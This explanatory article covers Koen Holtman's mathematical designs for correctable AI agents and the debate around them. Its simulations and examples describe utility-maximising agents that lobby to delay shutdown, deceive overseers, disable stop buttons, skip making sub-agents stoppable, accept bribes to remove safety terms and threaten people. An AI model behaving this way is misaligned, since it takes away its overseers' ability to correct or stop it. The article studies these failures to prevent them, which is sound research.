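# Holtman Systems Research: Koen Holtman's designs for correctable AI agents and his work on EU AI standards

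## Koen Holtman, his company, and the problem of correcting an AI agent

Koen Holtman is a Dutch systems architect who has worked as an independent AI safety researcher since May 2019. Between 2019 and 2021 he published mathematical designs for AI agents that have no direct incentive to stop people from switching them off or giving them new goals. Most of this work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means hypothetical future systems that solve general problems at least as well as people do. In November 2022 he joined JTC 21, the joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC that writes standards to support the EU's AI Act.

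Holtman Systems Research is Koen Holtman's one-person company. His profile on LessWrong, a web forum with many AI safety researchers among its members, says that he uses the company name for his standards work and pays for his research himself. He is the sole author of his 2019 and 2020 papers, which give "Eindhoven" as his only affiliation.

Holtman has a doctorate in software design from Eindhoven University of Technology. He did the research at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where he worked on software to store data from the CMS experiment, which was expected to produce a petabyte (a million gigabytes) a year. In *Prototyping of CMS Storage Management*, Holtman (2000) describes the project as a "designer's Ph.D.", which aims to build something that meets its users' needs, whereas an ordinary doctorate aims to add to knowledge. He addressed the most urgent risks to the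 storage system first, building a prototype or a simulator to study each one and moving on once the remaining risk was small compared with the others. *Computing and Data Management for CMS in the LHC Era*, by Holtman, van Lingen and colleagues, covers further work on the experiment and lists his affiliation as the California Institute of Technology. According to Data Skeptic's *AGI Can Be Safe*, the notes to a podcast interview, he has 20 years of experience in industrial research and development and 10 in creating standards. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, says he was a systems architect at several industrial organisations.

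Holtman brought his engineering habits to AI safety. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) uses a practice from the safety engineering of physical machines, which is to stack several independent safety layers that each lower the risk of a bad outcome. He does not claim that his own layer eliminates all risk.

### The agent that maximises utility

Holtman's 2019 and 2020 designs apply to one kind of agent, the utility maximiser. At each time step, the agent takes an action and the world moves from its current state to a new one, with a certain probability for each possible new state. A reward function *R* gives the agent a number for each step. The agent's utility is the sum of these numbers over time, with later ones counting for less: Σ γ<sup>t</sup>R<sub>t</sub>, where *t* counts the steps and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With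 a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 at every step counts as 10 now, 9 at the next step and 8.1 at the one after, and the infinite series adds up to 100.

A policy is a rule that takes the current state and returns the next action. The best policy has the highest expected utility, which is the average utility over all possible futures, weighted by their probability. To find that policy, the agent needs a world model, an internal model that predicts the results of its actions. The states, actions, probabilities, rewards and discount factor together form a Markov decision process.

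*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020; first version August 2019) treats everything in the universe as a physical process, including the agent, the people around it, their emotions and institutions, falling apples and the weather. Persuading a person or blocking a door is therefore an action like any other, and the agent will choose it whenever it leads to more expected utility.

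### Why a goal protects itself

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification, and this is the consequence that concerns Holtman. Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract it.

An agent judges every possible future by its current utility function. If someone replaces that function, the agent's later actions will serve the new goal and will usually score badly by the current function, so the agent has reason to prevent the replacement. In a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) used the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would fail at its original goal and then work against it. A similar argument applies to being switched off, since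 a chess robot without power wins no more games. In the numerical example above, an agent that someone stops after the first step collects 10 instead of a possible 100, so it gains by preventing the stop if doing so reduces its total by less than 90.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A utility function might refer to its own stored copy and reward the agent for changing it. Storing the function might take so much memory that the agent benefits from deleting parts of it. Or an agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals and show this to its rivals to deter them. He thought the first two unlikely in practice and the third more interesting, but none of them helps someone who wants to correct a faulty machine.

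An agent may try to prevent its correction without malice, even if it knows that its makers meant to give it a different goal, because it still ranks its options by the goal it has. To do this, it needs a world model good enough to foresee the correction, and actions that could prevent it. Holtman notes that a self-driving car poses no great difficulty, because engineers can fit an emergency switch that nothing under the car's control can reach. This is harder with an agent that can build or take over new machinery, which he says includes any sufficiently advanced AGI agent with an Internet connection.

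### The five desiderata of 2015

The problem acquired its present name in October 2014, when MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced a report on what it called corrigibility. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Three of the report's writers, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked there; the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They presented it at a workshop in January 2015. Corrigibility, in the sense Holtman took from them, is the property of an agent that does not resist authorised people who stop it or change its goals. (Other writers have since used the word differently.)

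Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied the simplest kind of correction, a button that shuts the agent down. Their model has three steps: the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts once more. The programmers have written a normal utility function for the agent's work, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown utility function that rewards stopping safely. The task is to combine the two into one function that meets five requirements, the desiderata:

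1. The agent must have an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It must have no incentive to prevent the press. This covers deceiving the programmers as well as guarding the button.
3. It must have no incentive to press the button itself or to cause anyone else to press it.
4. It must have an incentive to build sub-agents and successors (other machines or programs that act for it or replace it) only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
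5. Otherwise, it should maximise the normal utility function. Without this requirement, a machine that never did anything would pass.

The list is still in use: Nayebi (2026) restates it as the definition of corrigibility.

The obvious remedies do poorly against it. One is to penalise the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button. Soares and colleagues object that the agent keeps its original incentive, so it has reason to look for forms of deception the penalty does not cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. Another remedy is to leave the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it has to learn from people what they value. But the programmers may also make a mistake in the rule by which it learns. In their example, an agent whose task is to maximise people's inner satisfaction would study whether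 opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop the drugging.

A third approach gives the agent a fixed reward for shutting down, but the right amount is difficult to set. Suppose normal work is worth 100, shutdown is worth 20, and the programmers are as likely to press the button as not. The agent can then expect 60. If it diverts 5 of the value of its normal work to deceiving the programmers, and this cuts the chance of a press to one in ten, it can expect 87.5. If the reward for shutdown is 200 instead, the agent gains by getting the button pressed, perhaps by doing harm on purpose to alarm the programmers. The incentive to interfere disappears only when both outcomes are worth the same. A designer can hardly set the right reward in advance, because the value of normal work changes as the agent runs. For example, an agent that wins a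 lottery has much more to lose from a shutdown.

### Indifference

Armstrong (2010) had already proposed a way to keep the two outcomes equal. *Utility indifference* imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a guard holding a detonator who will destroy it at the first sign of betrayal. An ordinary utility maximiser that meant to betray people would first seize the detonator or deal with the guard. Armstrong's proposal adjusts the AI's utility function so that it expects the same utility whether or not the explosives go off, and leaves everything else unchanged. Seizing the detonator would then gain the AI nothing and add a step that makes its plan more likely to fail, so it will most likely leave the detonator with the guard. The designers can make this adjustment without understanding the rest of the utility function.

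The forum post *Proper value learning through indifference* explains the same idea with an example about charity. A donor gives £10 a day to a charity that fights malaria, and thinks a pound to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. The donor would neither gain nor lose by giving the £10 to Oxfam instead if somebody else sent £9 to the malaria charity. For a machine, the compensation can simply be utility. In Holtman's designs, it is a balancing term added to the reward when the goal changes.

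Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, extended the method from a single event to a change of goals. His agent fully pursues its old goal until the change and its new goal afterwards, and has no reason to hasten or delay the change. This applies only to kinds of change that its designers have approved, so that not just anyone can rewrite its values.

Indifference does not make the agent want to be corrected. Holtman describes the button press as a special "ritual" that people can perform to change the agent's utility function. An indifferent agent has no motive to investigate the values or emotions behind the ritual, though that knowledge would be very useful to an agent that hoped to talk people out of performing it. The method is appealing because it requires little of the designer. In its overview of this family of methods, *'Indifference' methods for managing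 agent rewards* (2017) says they rely on fairly simple manipulations of the reward, which people could carry out even on a reward too complex for them to understand.

### Why the problem stayed open

Soares and colleagues tested a version of indifference in their three-step model. They proved that their agent shuts down when it sees that someone has pressed the button and that it will not give up anything, however small, just to make a press more or less likely, but two faults remained.

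The worse fault concerns sub-agents. Suppose the agent is running a construction project and has to write the software for the heavy machinery. With a little extra work, it could make the machines halt safely when the button is pressed. The shutdown utility function may penalize runaway machinery as severely as the programmers like, but the compensation cancels the penalty exactly, because it is designed to keep the two outcomes equal. The extra work still counts as a loss. So the agent skips it, however small the effort and however dangerous the machines, and the design fails desideratum 4. According to the four authors, Armstrong's own version avoids this fault but leaves the agent acting as if it held false beliefs, which can lead it into bad gambles.

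The other, odder fault is that the agent can have reason to cause a button press after bad news. In their example, a coin toss will bring the agent 10 units of utility for heads and nothing for tails, so by watching the coin it can expect 5. It could also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, which gives the agent 10. The compensation gives it the same utility when the button is pressed, so with the arm it expects 10 however the coin lands, even though the arm does not affect the toss. An agent without access to the button could get the same effect by committing itself to do damage after every disappointment, so that people press the button. This breaks desideratum 3, and the reverse case, in which the agent removes things that would trigger a press after good news, breaks desideratum 2.

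The authors thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might solve the coin problem, but they were less hopeful about sub-agents, because there the compensation itself causes the trouble. They also saw a conflict between two of their desiderata. Desideratum 4 requires the agent to spend effort on keeping its creations obedient, while desideratum 5 requires it to get on with its normal work, and the list doesn't specify how much of that work it should give up. Requiring obedience "at all costs" would not settle the question, because the agent might then keep checking its off switch forever. "Shut down" is also hard to define for a machine halfway through putting up a building, where dropping every tool at once could endanger people nearby. The authors concluded that no solution yet existed, and that one might require giving up utility maximisation altogether.

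Holtman kept utility maximisation. His first paper builds on Armstrong's indifference and claims to satisfy all five desiderata, a claim that readers soon disputed. His main works, with the dates on which he announced them on LessWrong, are:

- August 2019: *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, on a safety layer for agents with a stop button.
- July 2020: *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, on an input terminal through which people give a running agent new goals.
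- February 2021: *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), on agents that plan in a deliberately altered model of the world.
- December 2021: *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, on what society can demand of the people who design AI.

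## The 2019 stop-button design and the dispute over what it proved

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* describes a safety layer that engineers could add to any utility maximiser by changing its reward function. Holtman developed a simulator, a mathematical model and a set of proofs together, using the results of each to guide the others. The simulated agent does not learn, but it predicts the future perfectly by running a copy of its small world, so it finds every loophole that world allows. Holtman calls it superintelligent in that limited sense.

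### The car factory

The agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones, and it earns a reward of 2 per petrol car and 1 per electric car. People prefer petrol cars at first because they are cheaper. Over time they discover the disadvantages, and if the agent leaves them alone, they press a button at the end of step 6 to stop petrol production. From then on a petrol car earns minus 2, and an electric car still earns 1.

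The agent can also build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. It gives up one car, worth 2, but each step of delay replaces electric production worth 10 with petrol production worth about twice as much. The uncorrected agent therefore lobbies for a later press whenever it has any power to do so. If one act of lobbying delays the press by 0.6 of a step, the agent lobbies in 12 of the first 14 steps, and the press comes after step 14. If one act delays it by five steps, lobbying one step in five is enough to keep people from pressing the button before the run ends. The agent switches to electric cars once they press, so it meets the first of the 2015 desiderata. It fails the second, which rules out any incentive to prevent the press.

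One remedy is to raise the reward for electric cars after the press. Holtman tried several values, with lobbying power fixed at 0.6. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for delay, at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press, and at exactly 2 it stopped lobbying. But the designers would again have to fix this amount in advance, and if they left the choice until the press, the agent could lobby over that too. Holtman credits Armstrong with the solution of having the agent calculate the right amount itself at the moment of the press.

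### The balancing term

Before the press, the corrected agent uses R'<sub>N</sub>, its normal reward function R<sub>N</sub> plus a safety penalty described below. After the press it uses R<sub>S</sub>, the function that defines shutdown behaviour, which in the factory means giving up petrol cars. In the first step after the press it also receives a balancing term:

f<sub>c</sub> = V(R'<sub>N</sub>, R'<sub>N</sub>x) − V(R<sub>S</sub>, R<sub>S</sub>x)

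Here *x* is the state of the whole world apart from the agent's reward function. The first V is the utility that an agent with the old reward function could expect if it carried on from that state, and the second is the same for an agent with the new function. The first term makes up for the utility the agent loses when the button is pressed. The second subtracts the utility it will get under the new function, so that it gains nothing by getting the button pressed sooner.

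The arithmetic is simplest if the factory runs forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, petrol production at 20 per step is worth 200 and electric production at 10 per step is worth 100, so the balancing term is 100. After a press, the agent receives 100 at once and expects another 100 from electric cars, for a total of 200, the same as if nobody had pressed the button. One step earlier, a full step of petrol production gives it 20 + 0.9 × 200 = 200, and a step with lobbying gives it 18 + 0.9 × 200 = 198. Lobbying therefore lowers its total, whenever the press comes. In the actual simulation, only 19 steps remain after the press, so the two production values are about 173 and 86.5, and the balancing term is 86.5. The corrected agent never lobbied in Holtman's runs, even when one act of lobbying could have moved the press by five steps.

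Until someone presses the stop button, the agent plans more or less as if nobody ever will, although it can predict the exact moment of the press. It therefore turns down an upgrade that would double its output of electric cars, and in step 6 it stops work to improve a petrol line that it will never use. Holtman accepts this inefficiency for the sake of safety.

His term also differs from the one Soares and colleagues tested, which uses the utility the agent would expect given that nobody presses the button. If the agent is certain that a press is coming, this condition has a probability of zero and the expectation is undefined. Holtman's term starts from the world just after the press, which avoids the problem and also stops the agent from treating bad news as impossible. He tested this with his own version of the coin and the button-pressing arm, in which a win yields 20 cars and a loss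 none. An agent with the 2015 term gambled even with a 30% chance of winning. Holtman's agent refused at 40% and was willing to gamble from 50%, as the odds alone would justify. But it still arranged for its own button to be pressed, which violates the third desideratum. Holtman's response is to ensure that building such an arm requires a lot of resources.

### A reward function inside the world

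The most discouraging result of the 2015 work by Soares and colleagues was that their agent would give up nothing to keep its successors stoppable. Holtman attributes this partly to their model. It used what he calls a "Platonic" reward function, which exists outside the modelled world, where nothing can damage or change it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman puts the function inside the world, in the agent's computational core, where the agent itself, people or an accident could alter it. At each step the agent follows whichever function it finds there, but it judges possible futures by the one it has now. The drive to preserve goals that Omohundro described then helps the designers, because the goal that the agent protects includes its stop function.

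The balancing term does not cancel this incentive. Suppose the agent rewrites R<sub>S</sub> so that its successor will keep building petrol cars after the press. In the endless factory, the successor loses 20 per step under the original function, for a total of 200. The balancing term is still 100, because it is based on an agent with an intact R<sub>S</sub>. The total is therefore minus 100 instead of 200, so the agent leaves R<sub>S</sub> alone. Holtman proves that the agent will avoid any rewrite of R<sub>S</sub> that would change its successor's behaviour, provided there is some chance of a press and the successor would itself be corrigible. In the simulator, the agent was indifferent to a rewrite that raised the reward for petrol cars after the press to 0.5, since its successor would still build electric ones, but it would not raise the reward to 1 or more.

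### The sixth desideratum and sub-agents

The term does cancel the agent's loss from damage to machinery it will need after the press. If the electric assembly line breaks down, even an agent with an intact R<sub>S</sub> would earn less, so the amount subtracted in the balancing term falls by as much as the agent loses. In one of Holtman's simulations, the agent could prevent a failure of electric production in step 10 by giving up one car in step 3. It did not, so it built electric cars for only three steps after the press and then stood idle.

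Holtman therefore added a sixth desideratum: the agent must have an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators (the equipment through which it acts) that it will need for minimally successful shutdown behaviour. The penalty g<sub>c</sub> serves this purpose:

g<sub>c</sub> = −10,000 if V(R<sub>S</sub>, R<sub>S</sub>x) < τ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold τ was 5 in the simulations, so the agent incurred the penalty in every step in which an agent with the shutdown goal, placed in the same world, could expect a utility of less than 5. Because the penalty g<sub>c</sub> is part of R'<sub>N</sub>, it also counts in the imagined future on which the balancing term is based. The timing of the button press therefore doesn't affect the penalty, and the penalty gives the agent no reason to lobby. With the penalty in place, the agent gave up the car and kept its electric line working.

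The penalty also helps with some sub-agents. Holtman let the agent build a second petrol line and choose, at the same price, a sub-agent to run it that either obeyed a stop signal or ignored it. With the balancing term alone, the agent was indifferent between the two. With g<sub>c</sub>, it chose the stoppable version, because a petrol line that nobody could stop would push the expected utility after a press below the threshold. When Holtman cut the balancing term to nine tenths of its full value, the agent again chose the stoppable line, but it started to lobby a little.

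None of these versions would ensure that people could stop a sub-agent that makes only petrol *engines*, because R<sub>S</sub> counts finished cars. Holtman suggests several remedies, such as a market in which stoppable components are always cheaper, or penalties based on something like property rights. He ultimately assumes that an advanced agent will prefer sub-agents it can stop and redirect, because it can't be sure which tasks it will need them for later. This is plausible for an agent in an unpredictable world, but his own simulated agent knows its future exactly, so it would have no such reason to prefer them. His claim to satisfy the fourth desideratum therefore rests on a proof for the agent's own reward function and an assumption for many of the sub-agents it builds.

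### What the proof requires

The main proof has three conditions:

1. At every step, one of the agent's best available actions leaves its reward function exactly as it is. This must also hold for agents that use R'<sub>N</sub> or R<sub>S</sub> alone.
2. The rewards do not depend on which of these functions the agent has in its core.
3. The rest of the world does not react to which function is in the core.

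Holtman proves that, under these conditions, the agent acts exactly like an R'<sub>N</sub> agent before the press and exactly like an R<sub>S</sub> agent from the press onwards. This satisfies the first desideratum, and also the fifth if one allows for the small changes in behaviour that g<sub>c</sub> causes.

The second and third desiderata also depend on engineering. The balancing term makes the agent indifferent to the change of goals, but the agent could still have another reason to touch the button. It would press or disable the button if doing so raised car production by 1% in that step, and would leave it alone if doing so lowered production by 1%. Designers therefore have to ensure that interfering with the button lowers production. Holtman suggests a remote centre that keeps sending signed messages permitting the agent to continue, with silence counting as a press. To disable this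 button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key.

He discovered why the third condition mattered when he could not complete the proof without it. If the world can react to the agent's reward function, the agent can build a device that sabotages electric production whenever it detects R<sub>S</sub> alone in the core. The real agent's core contains a full reward function of which R<sub>S</sub> is only one part, so the device goes off only in the imagined world where the agent calculates the second half of the balancing term. In the endless factory, if this cut the second half from 100 to 0, the balancing term would double to 200. The agent would then build the device and lobby for an early button press to collect the bonus.

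Holtman calls this "virtual self-sabotage". A LessWrong page on Armstrong's utility indifference records a similar warning from Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, who distrust any formula with a minus sign in front of a utility function. An agent with such a formula gains by making the subtracted part smaller. Holtman's improved version, in an appendix, keeps the agent's full reward function in the core of the imagined agent too, so the device has nothing to detect. The proof for this version needs only the first condition, restated for the new design.

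### The Weasel and the Cat

The first condition fails in what Holtman calls hostile universes, which he illustrates with two animals. One, the Unstoppable Weasel, gets into the agent's core and chews the wiring. The agent can't stop it, so no design can be corrigible in that universe.

The Bribal Cat appears just before step 3 and offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its balancing term. The agent refuses an offer of four cars but accepts six, and then lobbies like the uncorrected agent. At some levels of lobbying power, it starts lobbying before the Cat arrives, to put its future self in a better position. Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, and the agent held out until the offer reached 5,006 cars. But an agent with a very large penalty may spend heavily on protecting itself from giant meteorites, and a blackmailer could get two cars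 out of it with a barely credible threat. Holtman left open how to make an agent fail gracefully when an attack succeeds.

### The dispute

The first objection came in August 2019 from a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper about trained systems that acquire goals their makers did not intend. Commenting under Holtman's LessWrong announcement, *New paper: Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, the critic doubted that a model trained on such a reward function would learn to behave accordingly in every case. Holtman agreed that training might lose some of the indifference. He preferred to add the layer to the finished agent, which is easy for the agents in his paper, but he did not know whether anyone could do it to a neural network. This is a serious limitation, because today's most capable AI systems are neural networks. The critic replied that a model might also act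 dangerously during training, before anyone had added the layer.

Holtman also learned from the exchange that people meant different things by "corrigibility", and in 2021 he published a forum post that mapped the meanings. Besides the original sense, he described a broader one in which the agent helps people work out what their goals are. He treats this as a separate matter, since an agent could ask useful questions and still refuse any update to its own goal. For agents that learn from a reward signal, he suggests asking whether people stay in control of the goal revealed by the agent's behaviour, because such an agent might tamper with the source of the signal or manipulate the people who provide it. He also noted that perfect corrigibility can conflict with safety, because an agent that never resists will not stop someone from pressing the button by accident. By then he avoided the word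 "corrigibility" in his technical papers where he could.

Definitions have kept changing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) leaves out the repair and preservation of safety measures. It also allows an agent to encourage its own shutdown, since that may be desirable if the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe.

In the thread under Holtman's post, Yudkowsky asked who had coined the word "corrigibility". Another reader established that Robert Miles had suggested it on Facebook in May 2014. Yudkowsky added that he had not yet looked at the 2019 paper, but would be very surprised if it fulfilled the claims in its abstract, and that nobody should take such large claims at face value. Holtman replied that he didn't find them especially large and invited him to say more once he had read it. Yudkowsky did not return to the subject in the thread or identify a specific error in the paper.

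Alex Turner, who had done mathematical work on power-seeking in AI, read about six pages and gave more detailed objections. He thought Holtman was calling an agent corrigible after showing only that it satisfies a formal property, which might match corrigible behaviour in certain situations. Holtman answered that the paper lists six properties and states the conditions under which they hold, and that mathematicians often use a word in both a formal and an informal sense. In 2019 he had assumed readers would connect the word "corrigible" with the 2015 list.

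That is a fair defence of the body of the paper, but less so of the abstract, where Holtman promises to add corrigibility to "arbitrarily advanced" agents. Turner suggested a weaker reading, that the layer significantly raises the probability that such agents will not resist correction, and Holtman agreed that this was what he had meant. The second version of the paper, from April 2020, also supports Turner's distinction, since Holtman notes there that an agent can satisfy all six desiderata and still lobby for other reasons.

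Turner also asked how an agent that receives only a 0 or a 1 from its button could tell a person pressing it from a rock falling on it. Holtman replied that it doesn't need to. Any press should stop the agent, and he would rather put up with an occasional accidental stop than trust a learned system to tell people from rocks in every emergency. This answers the question about the rock. It doesn't settle Turner's wider concern, which was how to tie a formal goal to the right things in a messy, learned model of the world. The proofs assume that the agent's sensors report correctly, and they give the agent the full state of the world. (For agents that see only part of their surroundings, Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, later proved guarantees with a different design.)

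Holtman's reply on learned models was to test them thoroughly and then keep their surroundings within the range of the tests. In his example of a paperclip factory, physical barriers and human overseers with a kill switch keep the agent inside and unfamiliar technology out. Turner objected that people might not survive the testing of an AGI, and that nobody can stop the world from changing. Holtman said that risk can't be eliminated and that the aim should be to reduce it, as engineers do with other dangerous machines. This is reasonable advice, but it depends on the factory's barriers, and his theorem doesn't cover how well they will hold.

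Turner and Holtman disagreed most over whether indifference is enough. Turner considered it necessary but not sufficient, because a corrigible mind should understand that its own motives may be flawed and defer to people for that reason. Holtman agreed that he would not know how to formalise such humility and said that he had not tried. Turner also argued that, if the paper's claim were true, Holtman could turn AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, into a version guaranteed not to obstruct people. Holtman conceded that AIXI can make prediction errors that the agent in his proofs cannot, and that these could weaken the layer. He advised against building an AGI that rebuilds its own reasoning from the ground up.

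Neither critic raised the problem of sub-agents, where the paper relies on an assumption, and researchers have continued to work on it. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, posted in January 2024, aims to design an agent that responds to its button without manipulating the button, and that wants the same of every agent it creates and every agent those create in turn. According to the post, MIRI found roughly this combination the hardest to achieve.

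## Changing an agent's goals while it runs: the 2020 and 2021 designs

A stop button allows one correction, which the designers have to define in advance. In his 2020 paper, Holtman replaced the button with an input terminal that lets authorised people change a running agent's goal as often as they like. He expects the first version of any complicated goal to contain loopholes that people will discover only by watching the agent. Some loopholes could be fatal to the people who discover them, so he describes the agent as safer rather than safe.

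### A goal inside a goal

The agent has two reward functions. The container reward function is built in and never changes. It scores each step with the payload reward function that people last uploaded. The agent's drive to protect its goals then applies to the container, and people can still replace the payload.

This arrangement would be dangerous by itself, because the agent could gain by talking people into uploading a payload with an enormous reward at every step. Holtman considered penalties for manipulation. But with so much at stake the agent would search hard for gaps in them, and nobody knows how to build a sensor that reliably detects manipulation. He therefore adapted the balancing term from his 2019 design. Let *i* be the current payload function, *p* the one from the step before, and *x* the rest of the world, including the terminal's hardware and people's state of mind. When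 *i* and *p* are the same, the agent receives only the payload reward. When they differ, it also receives:

V<sub>p</sub>(ipx) − V<sub>i</sub>(ipx)

As in 2019, this term is the old goal's expected utility minus the new one's, so the agent's total stays the same whichever payload people choose. The term works for any number of changes.

Holtman proves that this agent always takes the action that would be best if its current payload were permanent. The proof requires only that *p* correctly reports the previous payload. He also proves that the agent acts identically in two worlds that differ only in who or what controls the terminal's future signal, for example if a committee chooses the payloads in one and a coin toss in the other. As in 2019, this second proof also requires that the rest of the world does not react to the signal inside the agent's computer, except through the agent's actions.

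The agent does not judge the changes. In one of Holtman's examples, it does not interfere when people switch the car factory from petrol to electric cars and later switch it back, even though switching back increases the risk of runaway global warming.

### Bureaucratic blindness

Holtman calls the agent's disregard for future changes "bureaucratic blindness". He compares it to a government agency that keeps granting solar panel subsidies until the day the policy ends, even though its staff know the scheme has failed. This blindness leaves the decision with policymakers, but it is wasteful.

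The 2019 agent had already improved a petrol-car production line that it would never use. In 2020, Holtman compared his agent with one that lacked the balancing term. Each had one chance to interrupt production and build machinery that would raise its output from 10 petrol cars per step to 16. The agent without the term, which had a lobbying power of 0.2, built the machinery if the chance came at step 3, 4 or 5, but not at step 6, when it could no longer make up the lost production. Holtman's agent built it even at step 6, just before people switched the factory to electric cars.

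Like the 2019 agent, the 2020 agent needs a penalty to make it maintain equipment that its current goal does not require. The 2019 penalty protected only electric car production, but the 2020 version can protect the agent's ability to pursue a set of goals, including unrelated ones such as making paperclips. The penalty is part of the payload, so people can adjust it through the terminal.

### Lobbying against an imagined attack

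The balancing term stopped all lobbying in the original car factory, but not in Holtman's second toy world. In that second world, if people upload the electric-car function and see the factory still making petrol cars, they conclude that the system is broken. After three such steps, or later if the agent lobbies them to wait, they attack the factory and disable its petrol machinery. The attack never actually happens, because the agent switches to electric cars when they upload the new function. But the agent still lobbies to delay the upload at lobbying powers from 0.4 to 0.8, though not at 0.3 or below, or at 1.0 or above.

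The agent lobbies because it plans as if its current goal were permanent, so it imagines a future in which it keeps building petrol cars after people have told it to stop. It accurately models how people would react, so in that future they attack. As in the original factory, the agent gains far more from a step of delay than it loses by an act of lobbying. A later upload would also mean a later attack, so the agent lobbies real people to postpone an attack that only the imagined people would carry out.

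The simulated runs also suggest why the early lobbying disappears at higher powers. The agent prefers to lobby late, because later losses count for less. At powers from 0.4 to 0.8, it lobbies at nearly every step between the imagined upload and the imagined attack, and still gains by starting before the upload. At 1.0 and above, it can delay the attack until the end of the run, or prevent it, without starting early. Holtman finds it encouraging that his safety layer works better as the agent becomes more powerful, but the strongest agents wait until after the upload only because they expect to be able to delay or prevent the attack then, which is less encouraging.

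### Planning in an altered world

In the second half of 2019, Holtman began looking for a way to draw these designs as causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from an agent's decisions to the states and rewards that depend on them. The diagram in his 2020 paper fitted the safe agent and the unsafe one equally well, because the arrows did not show the balancing term. He eventually gave up balancing terms and used two diagrams instead of one. He set out this approach, called counterfactual planning, in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*.

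One diagram shows the learning world, where the agent acts and collects observations. For a real machine, this is the real world. The agent's learning system uses the observations to build a function that predicts how the world will respond to each action. The other diagram shows the planning world, a model that starts from the current state and combines this prediction function with a reward function. At every step, the agent works out the best action in the planning world and takes it in the learning world. Holtman deliberately makes the planning world inaccurate, whereas designers ordinarily want it to be as accurate as possible.

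His example is an agent that makes paperclips and has an input terminal. It can make 10 clips in a step, or use the step to enter a new reward function that pays 10<sup>10000</sup> every time. In the unsafe version, the arrows in the planning world run from each step's terminal signal to that step's reward, so a new function changes all later rewards. In the safe version, Holtman reroutes the arrows so that every reward depends on the signal at the moment of planning. With a discount factor of 0.9 and 10 clips in any step spent on production, the first two steps are worth:

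| Action in the first step | Unsafe agent | Agent with rerouted arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Make 10 clips | 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 | 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 |
| Enter the new function | 0 + 0.9 × 10<sup>10000</sup> | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

The unsafe agent seizes the terminal. It would fight people for it even with a 1% chance of winning, because the potential gain is so large. For the agent with rerouted arrows, entering the new function would only waste a step of production, so it makes clips instead.

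Designers can check for this kind of indifference by looking at the diagram. If no chain of arrows runs from the agent's decisions through the terminal signal to a reward, the agent has nothing to gain by controlling the signal. The 2020 proofs show the same thing with much denser mathematics.

Holtman states that this agent behaves exactly like the 2020 one, so it has the same blindness and can lobby for the same reason. The people in its planning world have a terminal that does not work and may attack. If designers could read and edit the world model, they might give these imagined people powerful weapons to discourage the agent from starting a fight. Holtman warns that this could make the terminal agent more dangerous and cites his second toy world.

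### The short horizon and the three interlocks

Counterfactual planning also covers agents without a terminal, such as the short-horizon agent, which runs indefinitely but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. It never starts a project whose rewards would come only after that, so overseers can interpret its actions more easily, and mistakes in its reward function about the distant future matter less. People could also exploit the short horizon if they ever had to fight the agent.

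Another agent has three safety interlocks, each of which stops it for good:

- People can press an emergency stop button.
- A time limit stops the agent after a set number of steps, in case its overseers can no longer act.
- A cap stops it when the utility it expects in its planning world exceeds a set value.

The cap protects against an intelligence explosion, in which an agent becomes more capable so fast that its overseers cannot keep up. Holtman treats expected utility as a measure of power, whether that power comes from intelligence or resources. The cap would also stop an agent that discovered a way to give itself a reward of 10<sup>10000</sup>.

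None of the three interlocks exists in the planning world, so the imagined agent keeps working when the imagined people press the button. The real agent therefore has no direct incentive to guard the button.

### The failures Holtman concedes

The agent can still have an indirect incentive to keep people away from the button. Holtman describes a paperclip agent that considers threatening to kill everyone unless they help it make paperclips. The button does nothing in the agent's planning world, but the people there do not know this, so the threat works better if the agent first blocks their way to it. Real overseers would have to notice this and press the real button in time. If the plan looked promising enough, the cap might stop the agent before it took the first step. Otherwise, Holtman writes, the agent has become unsafe.

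The learning system can also make mistakes. In the 2020 paper, Holtman imagines an agent whose computer sits in a building with an alarm, and whose reward function penalises it for setting off the alarm. The agent paints pink polka dots on a robot and sends it into the building. Its learning system has never seen such a robot and wrongly predicts that the alarm will almost certainly stay silent. The agent then damages its own safety software. Unsafe exploration could also cause damage, because many learning systems take random actions to gather information, and one of these might break an interlock.

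Finally, the agent might take the terminal apart for spare parts and scrap metal, which are useful to it even though it is indifferent to the terminal's signal. Holtman recommends placing the terminal far from the factory and keeping a supply of cheaper parts nearby.

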